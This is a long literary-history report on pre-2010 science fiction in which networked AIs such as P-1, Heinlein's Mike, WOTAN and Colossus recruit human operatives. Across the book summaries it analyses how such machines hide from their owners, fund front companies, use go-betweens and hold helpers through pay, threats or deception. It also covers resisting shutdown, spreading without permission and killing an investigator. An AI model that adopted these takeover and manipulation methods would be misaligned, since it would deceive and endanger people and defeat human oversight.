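# Networked AIs that recruit human agents in science fiction before 2010

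## Why a machine without a body needs people

A networked AI is a fictional machine intelligence that runs on, or acts through, many connected computers and has no body of its own. In a small group of science fiction stories from the 1960s to the 2000s, such a machine commands no army and gets its way by finding money and then people to act for it. Some of those people never learn who employs them. Two of the best-known of these stories are Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) and William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), and Daniel Suarez's *Daemon* (2006) is a late example.

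In Ryan's novel, P-1 begins its recruiting at the office of Gregory Burgess, the programmer who wrote it as a young man and then forgot it. P-1 has since spread from computer to computer and become conscious. Gregory works at American File Drawer, a firm that sells computing services to other companies. In late 1976, by the dating in The PorPor Books Blog's *Book Review* (2011), the mainframe on which all the firm's work depends halts, and the typewriter attached to it prints "Call Gregory". Palo Alto Networks' *Cybersecurity Canon Candidate Book Review* (2018) describes his colleagues watching in astonishment as he sits down and talks with P-1 through the machine.

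By this point P-1 controls 23,000 computers, according to Palo Alto Networks, and it can access government records and transfer money through the banks' own systems. It still wants Gregory's help because it wants a computer built for it alone, and somebody has to design that computer, pay for it in a way that looks normal, and put it in a building. Kirkus Reviews (1977) described Gregory's first assignment as recruiting the one scientist whose storage technology could give P-1 lasting security.

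Software can copy itself, read files and send messages, but it cannot sign a lease, carry a box up a flight of stairs or stand guard at a door. Any plan that requires physical work therefore needs a person to do it, and any plan that involves a contract needs a person, or something that passes for one, to sign it. An operative is a person who carries out physical or social tasks for the AI, knowingly or not.

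Defence raises the same problem as expansion, because every computer that a networked AI occupies stands in a room that somebody else controls. P-1 starts on the IBM System/360, a line of machines whose consoles had an Emergency Power Off knob that shut down the entire system (*Iconic consoles of the IBM System/360 mainframes, 55 years old*, 2019). A program can hide from the people who might use that knob, or keep so many copies of itself that losing one machine hardly matters, but it cannot physically stop anyone from using the knob.

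Two devices help a fictional machine get people to act for it. A go-between is a person or invented identity that deals with operatives and hides the AI from them. A front company is a legally ordinary business that the AI controls and uses to pay, buy and hire. Both give the AI credibility as much as secrecy, since a builder who would refuse an order from a computer will accept one from a firm with a letterhead and a bank account.

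### Four questions and four holds

Authors have found quite different ways for a machine that can only send messages to get people to do physical work for it. This report compares the books by where the AI runs, where its money comes from, how it reaches its first helper, and what keeps that helper working.

Where the AI runs determines who can switch it off. A mind spread over thousands of other people's computers can survive losing any one of them, but it owns nothing and has to stay hidden. Moving into a single building may give it speed and privacy, but makes it easier for its enemies to find. Although a bank balance is just an entry in a computer, one that appears from nowhere invites an audit, so a careful author has to say whether the machine steals, earns or inherits its money, and why nobody notices.

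First contact is the most awkward step to write. With nobody yet to vouch for it, the machine must choose a person, get a message to that person and be believed, without alarming anyone who might shut it down. If its maker is dead, hostile or unknown, it has to approach a stranger. Ryan gives P-1 an unusually easy start. It finds Gregory's name in the remarks, the notes a programmer leaves in a program for human readers, and so can approach the one man with reason to take it seriously.

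After that comes the matter of why the helper stays. Four kinds of hold cover most of the possibilities, and an invented case will do for each:

- Pay: a van driver moves crates every Friday because $600 arrives every Thursday.
- Threat: a bookkeeper signs false invoices because the voice on the telephone knows what he stole ten years ago.
- Deception: a locksmith fits steel doors for a landlord who does not exist.
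- Shared belief: a student keeps a disk drive in her cellar because she thinks the program on it deserves to live.

Real cases will often mix these kinds of hold. The locksmith is also paid, so classifying him depends on which hold, if removed, would make him stop working. He would fit doors for any landlord who paid. If he would also fit them for a computer program that paid, the hold is pay, and the false landlord is only a convenience. If he would quit on learning the truth, the hold is deception.

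The distinction matters because each hold fails under different conditions. Pay works well for a front company, since wage-earners seldom ask who owns the firm, but it fails if the money runs out or a rival offers more. Threats work quickly but surround the machine with people who have a strong motive to destroy it. Deception is easy, though it limits the machine to requests that fit the story it has told. Believers can know everything and work without pay, but they are hard to find and may disagree with the machine. A hold can also weaken over the course of a book. According to SF Potpourri's *1977 near-future thriller still relevant in 2014* (2014), Gregory in Ryan's novel helps willingly at first but wavers once P-1's demands have grown from a modest computer to murder.

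### Which stories count

A story belongs to this group if its AI acts through a network, has no force of its own at the start, and gains human help. Together, these conditions exclude most of the famous thinking machines.

Limiting the subject to networked AIs excludes the robots and many of the giant computers. In *Computers in Fiction*, Franklin (2000) found two rather contradictory pictures of the computer in the fiction of the 1940s and 1950s: crowds of individual robots, each with a skull-sized mechanical brain, and a huge, isolated mass of panels, switches and vacuum tubes. A robot has little need to recruit people because it can act physically for itself. The isolated computer has no hands, and it can reach the outside world only through the staff in the room.

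This report also excludes the many stories in which the machine has force from the start. In Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926), a metal brain builds itself an army of robots 300 feet tall. The computer in D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966) is as immobile as P-1, but the American government has given it control of the nuclear arsenal. It can give orders to presidents whenever it chooses, and never has to persuade a stranger to rent a warehouse. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Computers* entry places the book among tales of huge computers with "delusions of grandeur and the power to back them up", and lists *The Adolescence of P-1* elsewhere, with stories of machines that become self-aware. A machine that starts with nothing and acquires deadly means later, as P-1 does, still counts.

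In some early stories about networked AIs, the machine recruits no one. Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946) closely anticipates the modern internet. Every home has a "logic" with a screen and keyboard, connected to central stores of knowledge. One logic, Joe, becomes autonomous and is comically over-helpful, but it uses no human agents. In Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964), the world's telephone network comes alive and also acts without human agents. Both stories show that writers imagined a mind on a network well before they imagined that such a mind would need people to work for it.

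This report includes programs that aren't conscious, as long as they can find a human helper and keep one. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction groups computer stories under several themes, including self-awareness, revolts against machine rule, and the fear of computers taking over.

A takeover scenario is a step-by-step account of how an AI could take control from people, written as argument or forecast rather than entertainment. Readers compare these scenarios with the novels because both must show how a program can use messages to cause physical effects. When a scenario and a novel give the same answer, the scenario's author may have taken it from fiction or worked it out by thinking about the same problem.

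### Mainframes, time-sharing, narrow AI and worms

The early books assume a kind of computing that most people no longer see. The University of Auckland's *Computing History Displays* describe serious computing from the 1960s through the 1980s as the work of mainframes, heavy and expensive machines kept in large air-conditioned rooms. An institution often had just one. Users punched their work onto cards and handed them to the computer centre, where operators ran the job on the machine and sent back a printout.

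IBM announced the System/360 family in April 1964. The Model 30, near the bottom of the range, had a central cabinet that weighed 1,700 pounds, held between 8 and 64 kilobytes of memory, and rented for $8,000 a month. The Model 75 cost $50,000 to $80,000 a month. SF Potpourri quotes an exchange from Ryan's novel in which a character asks about the size of a large computer's "brain" and hears that it is just under three megabytes. That is about the size of one photograph from a modern phone. For a program to gain more memory, someone had to deliver tons of equipment and pay a monthly bill.

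With a few exceptions, all the System/360 models could run the same software, although the fastest in the original line-up was 50 times as powerful as the slowest. A program that had learned to take over one model could in principle run on another. This makes Ryan's premise less fanciful than it would have been a few years earlier, when even machines from the same manufacturer were incompatible. IBM also metered use. According to *Iconic consoles of the IBM System/360 mainframes, 55 years old*, the standard rent covered a 40-hour week, a counter on the console recorded the hours, and the customer paid extra for any excess. Stolen computing time could therefore appear on an invoice. Ryan evidently knew this, since his P-1 falsifies the usage reports.

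Time-sharing let people outside the computer room use a mainframe. The Computer History Museum's *The Virtues of Sharing* explains that one machine can switch rapidly among many users, giving each the impression of having it to himself, because most tasks are small and a computer works much faster than a person types. MIT had such a system in 1961. Users connected by telephone line from a terminal, usually a kind of electric typewriter, and about 150 American businesses eventually sold the service, according to Quartz. This was useful to novelists because a stranger could now rent time on a powerful computer without meeting its owner, as Gregory does after leaving his university.

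Time-sharing did not supply a network in the later sense. The Computer History Museum's *Many People, One System* compares each time-sharing computer to a hub with spokes running out to its users, and adds that the hubs generally could not communicate with one another. There were exceptions, such as the American air-defence system SAGE, which had 23 connected centres. Ryan's thousands of mainframes, all within reach of one program, went far beyond the usual arrangement.

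Narrow AI is software that handles set tasks by rules or learned patterns, without general understanding. Gregory starts from an example of it in the novel, a magazine article about teaching a set of matchboxes to win at tic-tac-toe. The matchboxes improve with practice at that one game and can do nothing else. Science fiction has mostly passed over programs of this sort. A 2004 student survey, printed in Dynamic Subspace's *Recovered Writing* (2014), found that writers in the field were generally interested only in "strong AI", the self-aware kind that thinks as people do. Yet several steps in the recruiting plot need no self-awareness. A simple program can send a payment on a fixed date or post the same letter to a thousand addresses. Winning over a suspicious engineer is harder, and the novels differ on how much understanding a machine needs to do it.

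A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989), written after a worm disrupted computers across the United States in November 1988, distinguishes worms from viruses. A worm can run independently, while a virus inserts itself into a host program and acts only when that program runs. By these definitions P-1 is closer to a worm, though reviewers often call it a virus.

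The word "worm" came into computing from John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), in which a "tapeworm" program runs through a network and nobody can kill it. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) opens with a quotation from Brunner and then reports on real worms at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where more than 100 small computers shared a local network. These worms were less aggressive than fictional ones, since they could not take over a busy computer. A worm checked whether a machine was idle and, if it was, sent it a request to load a copy.

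One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running. By morning dozens of machines had crashed. The program had apparently become corrupted, and each computer it reached loaded the faulty copy and failed. Some of the computers available to the worm were behind locked doors, but the two researchers had prepared an emergency signal that ordered every worm on the network to stop. It worked, but it left 100 dead machines around the building. A crashed machine could not receive anything over the network, so no program, including the worm, could restart it, and someone had to go to the machine in person.

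## Computers that used people in fiction from 1966 to 1975

In the fiction of this decade, a government or laboratory has generally built the thinking machine, and technicians, guards or psychologists work beside it every day. The machine can usually find its first helper among them, which left authors free to develop other parts of the plot. By 1975 readers and viewers had encountered a computer that led a political movement under a false name and funded it through a shell company, another that controlled people by telephone, and a program that spread through a network and could not be removed. No author had yet combined all of these in one machine.

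### Mike and the lunar revolution

Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, serialized from December 1965 and published as a book in June 1966, comes closest to depicting a networked AI that recruits human agents. In 2075 the Moon is a penal colony of three million people, mostly former convicts, exiles and their descendants. They ship wheat to Earth and are governed by a Warden on behalf of the Lunar Authority. The Authority's computer, Mike, secretly helps the colonists overthrow the Warden and then win a war of independence.

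At first, Mike only computed the flight of pilotless freighters and ran the catapult that launched them, which took less than one per cent of its time. The narrator explains in the opening pages, reproduced in BingeBooks' *the moon is a harsh mistress*, that the Authority therefore kept adding hardware, including units that let Mike "boss other computers". Michael Kurland's *The computer in science fiction* quotes Heinlein's list of what Mike ended up running, which includes the telephones for the whole Moon, the air, water and sewage of several cities, and the accounts and payroll of the Authority and of many firms and banks that leased the service. Mike became conscious when its artificial neurons outnumbered those in a human brain. Heinlein thus suggested that a mind might appear by accident once a machine was big enough.

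Mike counts as a networked AI because it acts through many connected machines, but its mind is in one place. The Authority chose a single large computer because it cost less than several independent ones, though it was less safe. Kurland considered this a failure of foresight by Heinlein, because less than twenty years after the book appeared, it already seemed more likely that every house would have two or three computers. In the story, the arrangement destroys Mike when Earth's bombardment of the Moon cuts the computer off from the rest of its system. Engineers repair it and it resumes ordinary computing, but it never talks to anyone again.

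Mike gains its first helper without trying when Manuel O'Kelly-Davis, a computer technician called Mannie, discovers that the machine is awake and befriends it. Mannie is an unlikely rebel who says at the start of Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1997 edition), "Politics never tempted me". Mike comes closest to recruiting him when, out of curiosity, it asks him to take a hidden recorder to a meeting of the Authority's opponents. Police raid the meeting, and Mannie escapes with Wyoming Knott, a visiting activist, hides her and introduces her to Mike. He also brings in his old teacher, Professor Bernardo de la Paz.

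The Professor argues that the grain exports will eventually use up the Moon's water. Mike calculates that present policy will lead to food riots in seven years and cannibalism in nine. The three humans then ask Mike for the odds of overthrowing the Authority, and it puts them at one in seven.

After that, people do nearly all the recruiting. Mannie belongs to a group marriage of nine, and at least four of its members join the conspiracy. He enlists a 12-year-old girl, Hazel Meade, to lead the children who serve as lookouts and couriers. He also saves the life of Stuart LaJoie, an aristocratic tourist from Earth, and the conspirators then send LaJoie to Earth to turn opinion in their favour. The Authority's security chief also helps unintentionally. According to Shmoop's *The Moon is a Harsh Mistress Chapter 9 Summary*, he brings in troops and a passport system, and the new rules push an unpolitical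 population into resistance.

Mike makes a large secret organisation workable. Mannie, the Professor and Mike adapt an old method of human conspirators, which Daily Kos describes. They divide the members into cells of three, so that one arrest or defection can't expose the whole organisation, but keep enough links to pass messages. Communication in such an organisation is normally slow, because a message from the centre has to travel from cell to cell. Mike controls the telephones, so it can carry a message quickly without letting the Authority listen in.

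Mike also keeps all the conspiracy's records, so there are no papers for the police to find, and it gives the leaders a list of every Authority spy on the Moon. According to SuperSummary, the Professor prefers to leave the spies in place and keep them away from the real conspiracy. Mike still depends on Mannie alone to maintain its hardware, and about once a month it fakes a malfunction to give him an excuse to visit.

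The conspirators decide that a computer can't be chairman under its own name, so Mike invents Adam Selene, who leads the movement as Chairman of the Committee for Free Luna and serves as Mike's go-between. As the party grows and more members need to reach Selene, Mike gives him a face, a body and an office that exist only on a video screen, and later a secretary named Ursula, according to Shmoop. Mike can also imitate real people, and after the revolt it poses as the Warden in messages to Earth, which gives the new government time to prepare. Selene's weakness is that he can never appear in person. When troops from Earth invade, the Professor and Mike use the fighting to fake a hero's death for him, so no one ever learns that he had no body.

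Mike raises the money through what the novel calls a "pyramided swindle", skimming funds and laundering them into LuNoHo, a new company that, according to Shmoop, exists only on the books. LuNoHo fits the earlier definition of a front company, except that Mike shares control with human partners.

Heinlein seems to solve the problem of the unexplained bank balance by having Mike, the computer that moves the money, also keep the accounts of the Authority and of many banks. An auditor would have to get the figures from the same computer that moved the money. Mike's job also spares Heinlein from having to explain how the computer broke into the banks' systems, which a program without that job would have to do first.

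Most of the members stay because they want independence. They are also deceived about their chairman, Selene, and the leaders evidently thought the truth might lose them support, since they kept it hidden even after his "death". Mannie's motive is harder to classify. He knows exactly what Mike is and at first considers the revolt a lost cause, but friendship ties him to the machine. This resembles shared belief, but he is loyal to Mike more than to any programme. The friendship also matters to Mike. Beall, in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares Heinlein's computers to Pinocchio because the company of people who care about them turns them into persons.

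Readers have disagreed about whether the rebels use Mike or Mike uses them. EBSCO's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress by Robert A. Heinlein* describes Mike as assisting the rebels, and Franklin suggests that this is perhaps the most sympathetic role given to any fictional computer of the period. In a 1966 review for the magazine *Galaxy*, the critic Algis Budrys suggested that Mike might be manipulating the humans to improve its own position, which would explain why it stops speaking to them once the revolution has succeeded. Two years later he wrote that every review of the book, including his own, had been wrong not to name the computer as the protagonist.

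The plot partly supports Budrys. Mike sends Mannie to the meeting where he meets Wyoming, produces the forecast of cannibalism, and sets the odds that persuade three people to start a rebellion. Nobody else on the Moon could easily check those figures. Budrys's explanation of the ending is weaker, because the bombardment already accounts for Mike's silence, and a machine scheming for its own advantage is unlikely to have planned to be in the path of an attack. The novel allows Budrys's reading but doesn't require it. If Budrys was right, Heinlein had written a full recruiting plot in 1966 and hid it by using a narrator who never noticed it.

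A contributor to the Heinlein Society's *Heinlein Reader’s Discussion Group* (2001) made a different objection. Once Mike joins the plotters, this reader argued, they already control the Moon, and the rest is a show for the colonists and Earth. The objection has some merit. A computer that runs a city's air supply could have ruled by threat, which makes Mike much stronger at the outset than most machines in this group of stories. But Mike still needs people for physical work. The colonists kill the invading infantry in the tunnels, suffering three times as many casualties themselves. They also build a second catapult, hidden in plain sight on the surface, and when Mike falls silent, Mannie aims it at Earth by typing in the trajectories himself.

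### Machines that take over the mind

*The War Machines*, a four-part story in the BBC television series *Doctor Who*, began on 25 June 1966, about three weeks after Heinlein's novel came out as a book. Story editor Gerry Davis wanted a plot in which London's newly opened Post Office Tower "took over". He consulted several academics but found most of their ideas too limited by scientific reality. Kit Pedler of the University of London was more flexible and suggested a rogue computer. Ian Stuart Black wrote the scripts.

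The computer, WOTAN, stands in the tower, and in four days its makers will link it to other major computers across the world. It first hypnotises its creator, Professor Brett, and then the tower's chief of security, Major Green. Dodo, a young woman who travels with the Doctor, the hero of the series, is at a nightclub when Green passes her the control signal by telephone. WOTAN nearly captures the Doctor too when he telephones Brett. Its hypnotised workforce then builds twelve robotic War Machines at sites around London, including one in a Covent Garden warehouse.

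WOTAN thus easily overcomes the problems that a bodiless machine faces. Its first helper is the man who made it, and its hypnotised workers need no wages. It doesn't need a cover story, a threat or a cause to give people a reason to act, because people under hypnosis don't need one. Since it can reach people by telephone, anyone who picks up a receiver is a possible operative.

This kind of control fails if one machine is destroyed. The Doctor traps a War Machine, reprograms it and sends it to the tower, where it destroys WOTAN. The ten other machines still running stop at once, and the workers come to their senses. People who had been paid, or who believed in WOTAN, might have carried on.

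WOTAN also differs from Mike in what it wants people for. Its workers are building it twelve robot bodies, and once it has enough of them it will need much less human labor.

Martin Caidin used mind control again in his novel *The God Machine* (1968). Project 79 is a top-secret American government programme to create artificial intelligence. Steve Rand, a cybernetics technician and one of the main people behind the project, survives an attempt on his life before he realises that the machine has become conscious and is trying to control human minds and take over the world. He sets out to destroy it with a security agent and a mathematician. The government project gives the machine a building and money, but it also employs, on the same site, the people who built the machine and know best how to attack it.

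### HARLIE and the threat of the off switch

David Gerrold assembled *When HARLIE Was One* (1972) from short stories he had already published. HARLIE is an artificial intelligence modelled on the human mind, and the psychologist David Auberson is responsible for guiding it from childhood to adulthood. Much of the plot concerns HARLIE's fight against being turned off and the related question of whether HARLIE is human.

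Like Mike, HARLIE has a human companion from the beginning, in this case a man whose job is to look after the machine. The relationship matters more here because HARLIE's keepers may switch it off, even though they know what they have made. Mike's owners, by contrast, rely on it to keep the telephones and the air working and don't know that it is conscious. Gerrold therefore gave HARLIE a reason to win people over so that it can go on existing, rather than for conquest or revolution.

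The novel also contains one of the earliest fictional computer viruses, and one of the first uses of "virus" for a program that infects other computers. Gregory Benford's story "The Scarred Man" did this slightly earlier, in the May 1970 issue of *Venture Science Fiction*. Gerrold's 1972 book combined the idea of a program that spreads between computers with a thinking machine fighting for its life, but people had still deliberately built and raised that machine.

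### Colossus, which gives orders

In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), the American government gives a computer inside the Rocky Mountains irreversible control of the country's missiles, on the theory that an unemotional computer will keep the peace. The computer, Colossus, soon announces that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. The two computers begin exchanging scientific ideas faster than anyone can follow, and the alarmed governments cut the connection. Each machine then fires a missile at the other's country and refuses to shoot down the incoming one until the link is back. The leaders restore it, but thousands die in the explosions.

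From then on the machines issue instructions. They order the deaths of people they consider redundant, including Guardian's chief scientist, whom Soviet agents execute. Colossus tells its designer, Charles Forbin, to build it a more advanced computer on the Isle of Wight and evicts the island's residents to make room. It needs no money for this, and its first helper is Forbin, whom it watches constantly through cameras and microphones.

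Colossus still depends on people to maintain its missiles, so Forbin and his Soviet counterpart plan to disable them one by one during routine servicing. Forbin also pretends to be having an affair with a colleague, Cleo Markham, so that they can pass messages without the computer hearing. Colossus detects the sabotage, sets off the tampered warhead in its silo and punishes the Americans by having a Soviet missile fired at Los Angeles. Its threats work because it can watch nearly everything and kill on a huge scale, but its closest assistants still plot against it throughout the book.

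Other writers of the time gave their computers similar advantages. In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), as Franklin recounts, the American, Russian and Chinese war computers merge into one conscious being. It kills everyone on Earth except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture rather than to work for it.

### Brunner's tapeworm

John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) has the network that the other books lack, but no AI on it. In its early twenty-first-century America, computer networks hold everyone's records, and people with access to secret data have a great advantage. Nick Haflinger has run away from Tarnover, a government centre that trains gifted children to serve the state. He can program the network from any touch-tone telephone, and with a stolen access code he can give himself a new name and history within hours. At different times he passes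 as the pastor of a popular church and as a computer consultant. An AI would need the same skills to create a go-between.

Haflinger's most powerful tools are what Brunner called tapeworms. The name comes from the parasite, which has a head and a long train of segments, each able to produce more worms once it breaks off. Brunner's version has a head followed by segments of code, which act on databases and other systems as the program moves through the network. Several appear in the book:

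- An executive from a company that Haflinger has insulted releases one to destroy his church by cancelling all its utility services. Haflinger sends another to kill it.
- A second protects Hearing Aid, an anonymous telephone service where callers can confess anything, by preventing the authorities from monitoring the calls. It scrambles network traffic if anyone attacks it. Haflinger later replaces it with a tougher version that nobody can remove without dismantling the whole network.
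- The last one makes the government's secrets public and sends the details of official crimes to the people they harmed most. It is also designed to freeze criminals' accounts and direct money to those in need, if the public votes for this in a referendum held over the network.

These programs can do some of what Mike does, including moving money, and the last could take over much of the work of a government. Unlike Mike, they have no wishes of their own. Haflinger writes the worm that exposes the government, and the academics who help him while he prepares it have chosen to support him, not a program. When the government sends an aircraft to bomb the town that shelters Hearing Aid, he has to break into the military computers himself and forge the order that turns it back. This reverses the relationship in the other books, since people are using a program.

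Computer scientists took the word "worm" from Brunner, but a program of this kind already existed when he wrote. In 1971 Bob Thomas, at the American research company BBN, had written Creeper, an experimental program that moved between large computers over the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet. His colleague Ray Tomlinson then made a version that copied itself instead of moving, and historians of computing generally count this as the first worm. Creeper did very little once it reached a computer, and fiction writers still had to imagine such a program becoming conscious.

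A mind that grew out of a worm would have been in a much worse position than the thinking machines of the previous decade. Mike, WOTAN, Project 79, HARLIE and Colossus all had owners who housed them and people whose work brought them to the machine. The worm's mind would be running without permission on computers whose owners would delete it if they found it. It would have no lawful access to a bank's books, no missiles, and no visiting technician to notice that it could talk. No novel put a machine in that position until *The Adolescence of P-1* in 1977.

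## The Adolescence of P-1 (1977)

Thomas J. Ryan, born in 1942, was a troubleshooter in the computer industry, and *The Adolescence of P-1* seems to be his only novel. Its AI starts as a student's program and gradually acquires memory on other people's computers, a command of English, a human ally, a company, and finally a fortified building.

Summaries of the plot disagree about dates and numbers. The most trustworthy figures are in Donald Byrd's article *Science Fiction's Intelligent Computers* (*BYTE*, September 1981), which quotes the novel at length and gives exact counts.

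### From one computer to 20,195

In 1974 Gregory Burgess is a 21-year-old undergraduate at the University of Waterloo in Ontario. He becomes obsessed with taking over the "supervisor", the program that controls all the others on the university's IBM System/360. The hardware uses a "status word" to determine what each program may do. Gregory sets his own program's status word to zero so that the machine treats it as the supervisor. The university expels him after several near misses.

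A friend then tells him about the magazine article on matchboxes that learn tic-tac-toe. In the version Ryan's character explains, each box stands for a possible move and holds equal numbers of beads in two colours. The player shakes the box and draws a bead, and the bead's colour determines whether the player makes the move. After a loss, the player removes one bead of the drawn colour from each box used in the game, and after a win, the player adds one, so bad moves gradually disappear. The British researcher Donald Michie had built a real machine on this principle.

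Gregory applies the idea to breaking into computers. He fills almost four reels of magnetic tape with alternative subroutines that his program can swap in when others stop working. Byrd estimated that four reels would hold about 800,000 lines of code, far more than one student could plausibly write in his spare time.

Gregory rents time on a System/360 at a service bureau, a firm that runs other people's jobs for a fee, and his program takes over the operating system's supervisor. The computer can send jobs to distant machines by telephone line, so Gregory gets it to submit his program to them and takes them over too.

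His next version, which he calls The System, has a wider goal. It must learn to acquire storage on any computer it can reach, without interrupting that computer's normal work, and to find links to further computers. It must also avoid detection, and delete itself if the host's work requires it. The program has four parts. One captures supervisors, and another apparently replaces them. A "routine analyzer" works out what a block of machine instructions does, and a "routine generator" writes new instructions to perform a given function. The last two let the program read and rewrite itself.

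Gregory releases The System at 3:45 on 14 September 1974. It controls 114 computers within two days according to Byrd, or within one according to Kirkus Reviews. Palo Alto Networks reproduces what appears to be the status report Gregory receives, which lists 114 systems and 266,098 kilobytes, but then misreads the 114 as 144. If the printout is accurate, the program has taken about 2.3 megabytes per computer. Gregory grows uneasy and loads a routine to destroy The System. It stops answering him, so he assumes it is dead.

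In fact the program has overridden its instructions, and it spends the next two years growing. By the time it controls 7,700 systems, it has begun a history file, in which it records and analyses its past decisions to guide later ones. In passages quoted by SF Potpourri, the program takes 18 of the 48 megabytes of storage at one site at once without slowing the computer, and the history file eventually fills 115 megabytes on two dozen systems.

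P-1, as the program comes to be known, later tells Gregory that it became conscious because looking for storage and avoiding detection were enough like hunger and fear to start a mind once it had enough memory. Heinlein's Mike became conscious through size alone, but Ryan also gives P-1 drives, which give it a reason to keep expanding and to worry about its safety.

When P-1 contacts Gregory, it controls 20,195 systems with a total of 5,805 megabytes, or about 0.29 megabytes each. That is an eighth of the average in the first two days, which makes sense if the program began on large commercial machines and then spread to smaller ones. This later average is still more than four times the maximum memory of a Model 30, so either many of the computers were large or Ryan was also counting disks.

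The figure of 23,000 computers in Palo Alto Networks' review is therefore probably too high. The review also describes P-1 spreading over the ARPANET, which connected only about a hundred computers at the time.

Some summaries date the reunion to 1977, but The PorPor Books Blog puts it in late 1976. The conversation itself supports the blog's date, because P-1 mentions a modification that engineers made to the computer on 2 November 1976.

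### Crysto, Pi-Delta and the death of Burke

As P-1 learns about the world, it identifies power failures and people as dangers to itself. It also begins to suspect that there is a secret military computer centre in West Virginia, Pi-Delta, that runs battle simulations and works on codes. Pi-Delta has three linked IBM 360/105s, a model that Byrd doubted IBM ever built, and can run for long periods without outside support. P-1 already controls two computers that seem to be connected to the centre, and it uses them to look inside. The security staff notice quickly, and a Navy investigator, John Burke, begins hunting the intruder.

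P-1 has meanwhile read about Crysto, a new computer memory developed by Dr Wilfred Hundley that works at very low temperatures. It is faster than ordinary memory and big enough to hold all of P-1 in one place. The unit P-1 wants would store four gigabytes, about as much as 14,000 of its average machines. P-1 already occupies 5.8 gigabytes, but much of that presumably holds duplicates, which it keeps in case it loses a computer.

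Hundley is unlikely to take a job from a program, so P-1 needs somebody to approach him and picks Gregory, who wrote it. After the message at American File Drawer, Gregory first assumes a person is typing to him from another terminal. He enters the status command he invented in 1974, a string of letters and digits that nobody would guess, and P-1 replies with its current size. It then turns the computer's power off and on again. "I thought that would impress you," it tells him, and credits the modification of 2 November.

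A technician must have fitted the modification by hand. If P-1 ordered it, that technician was already working for P-1, and Gregory was only the first helper who knew whom he was working for.

P-1 gives Gregory a grant to work on Crysto full-time. He and Linda, his former girlfriend and now wife, set up a company to develop the memory and persuade Hundley to join. It is a front company in the sense used here, though Gregory, its founder, knows that P-1 is behind it. He is both an operative and a go-between, since Hundley at first deals with him rather than with P-1.

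Burke eventually realises that the intruder at Pi-Delta is a program and traces it to Gregory. He threatens Gregory with prison, and Gregory and Hundley go to Pi-Delta, where they persuade P-1 to act as the centre's security monitor. Burke's threat thus leads the government to give P-1 access to the building, which it had failed to break into by telephone.

At Pi-Delta, P-1 compiles a detailed personality profile of everyone it deals with and concludes that Burke is dangerous. While Burke is on a plane, P-1 alters the picture on a flight controller's screen. The controller trusts the screen and gives instructions that send the plane into the ground. By the definition used here, the controller is also an operative, though he has never heard of P-1, receives nothing from it and works for it for only a few minutes. P-1 only has to change the information he uses in his ordinary job.

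The military decides that P-1 is unstable and attacks the building. P-1 tries to send itself out over microwave links, but the soldiers find out and destroy the antennas. It then sets off explosive charges around the site, put there for its defence. Its human companions persuade it to let the soldiers in to save lives. When the soldiers start laying explosives in the computer room, Gregory tries to stop them and dies, and P-1 blows up everything left.

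Months later, Linda goes to the computer laboratory at Waterloo and types P-1's name. As she turns to leave, the terminal prints "cool it" in Pig Latin. P-1 has presumably survived because it never gave up the computers it had stolen. Ryan shows that a single building gives P-1 privacy and speed but is easy for an army to surround.

### Why Gregory helps

P-1's money is the least developed part of the plot. The funds come through the banks' computers, which also let P-1 hide the cost of its long-distance communication. Ryan cleverly calls the payment a grant, since researchers often get money from bodies they never visit, and nobody expects a grant to show a profit. The banks might still notice, though.

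Gregory has several reasons to help. The grant frees him from an ordinary programming job, and P-1 is the success he had wanted since he was a student. He also has few scruples, and Kirkus Reviews called him "likably amoral". SF Potpourri describes him as less an ally than a helpless victim of events he set in motion.

Threats appear late in the novel, and Burke makes the most explicit one. P-1's power is frightening once it has killed Burke, but Gregory started working for P-1 long before that.

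His death is the best evidence of why he is loyal to P-1. By then the grant is worthless, P-1 has committed murder, and the army is about to free him from it. Neither money nor fear explains why he would stand between the soldiers and the computer. He seems to feel responsible for P-1, as a parent might, so his loyalty is closer to Mannie's friendship with Mike than to employment. Other characters have weaker ties to P-1. Hundley gets the chance to build his invention on a scale nobody else would pay for, and the flight controller knows nothing.

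### Byrd's case against P-1

The first reviewers liked P-1 as a character and didn't much mind how it worked. Kirkus Reviews found the technical parts "almost impossible to follow" but P-1 itself "outrageously fetching". PaperBackSwap's *The Adolescence of P-1* reproduces a review credited to *The New York Times* that praised the idea of the computer as a child with awesome powers that is "little more than a baby emotionally".

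Byrd, who worked in academic computing at Indiana University, asked how P-1 had learned to speak. He compared Ryan's book with James Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), another novel by a computer professional in which a machine escapes human control.

Hogan's story opens on the Moon in 2028. Surveyors ask TITAN, a computer network covering the Earth and Moon, to remove a small ridge near them. They expect it to send earth-moving equipment in a few days. TITAN estimates 21 minutes, and after about that long, explosions flatten the ridge. TITAN has bombed it with 60-pound loads of ore from a giant launcher more than a thousand miles away, which had been throwing them into orbit to build space stations. The surveyors were a few hundred feet from the target.

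TITAN's managers can remove the limited intelligence they gave it a year earlier, or they can add more in the hope of giving it common sense. An experimental program called FISE shows how hard that is. FISE controls a simulated man named Hector, who has to fry an egg. Hector puts the egg in the pan unbroken, because someone has told FISE not to break eggs. When the researchers explain that breaking this one is fine, he crushes it in his fist and lets the mess drip into the pan.

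The project's leading expert, Raymond Dyer, fears that a smarter TITAN might start protecting itself and treat people as a threat. His team therefore builds a test system, Spartacus, on a space station, gives it a survival instinct and attacks it. They begin by switching off one processor, and after Spartacus solves that problem, the attacks grow more serious. The crew believe they can always cut the power, but Spartacus arranges for them to die with it if they do. The two sides finally cooperate because the damaged station will otherwise break up.

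Spartacus needs no human agents, since its makers have given it small flying machines for repairs. Byrd's interest was in how much the two computers learn, and he set out their circumstances side by side:

| | *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* | *The Adolescence of P-1* |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the story | 2028 | 1974 |
| Programmers | A team of AI experts | One undergraduate |
| Knowledge of the world | Limited, and taught by people | Enormous, and self-taught |
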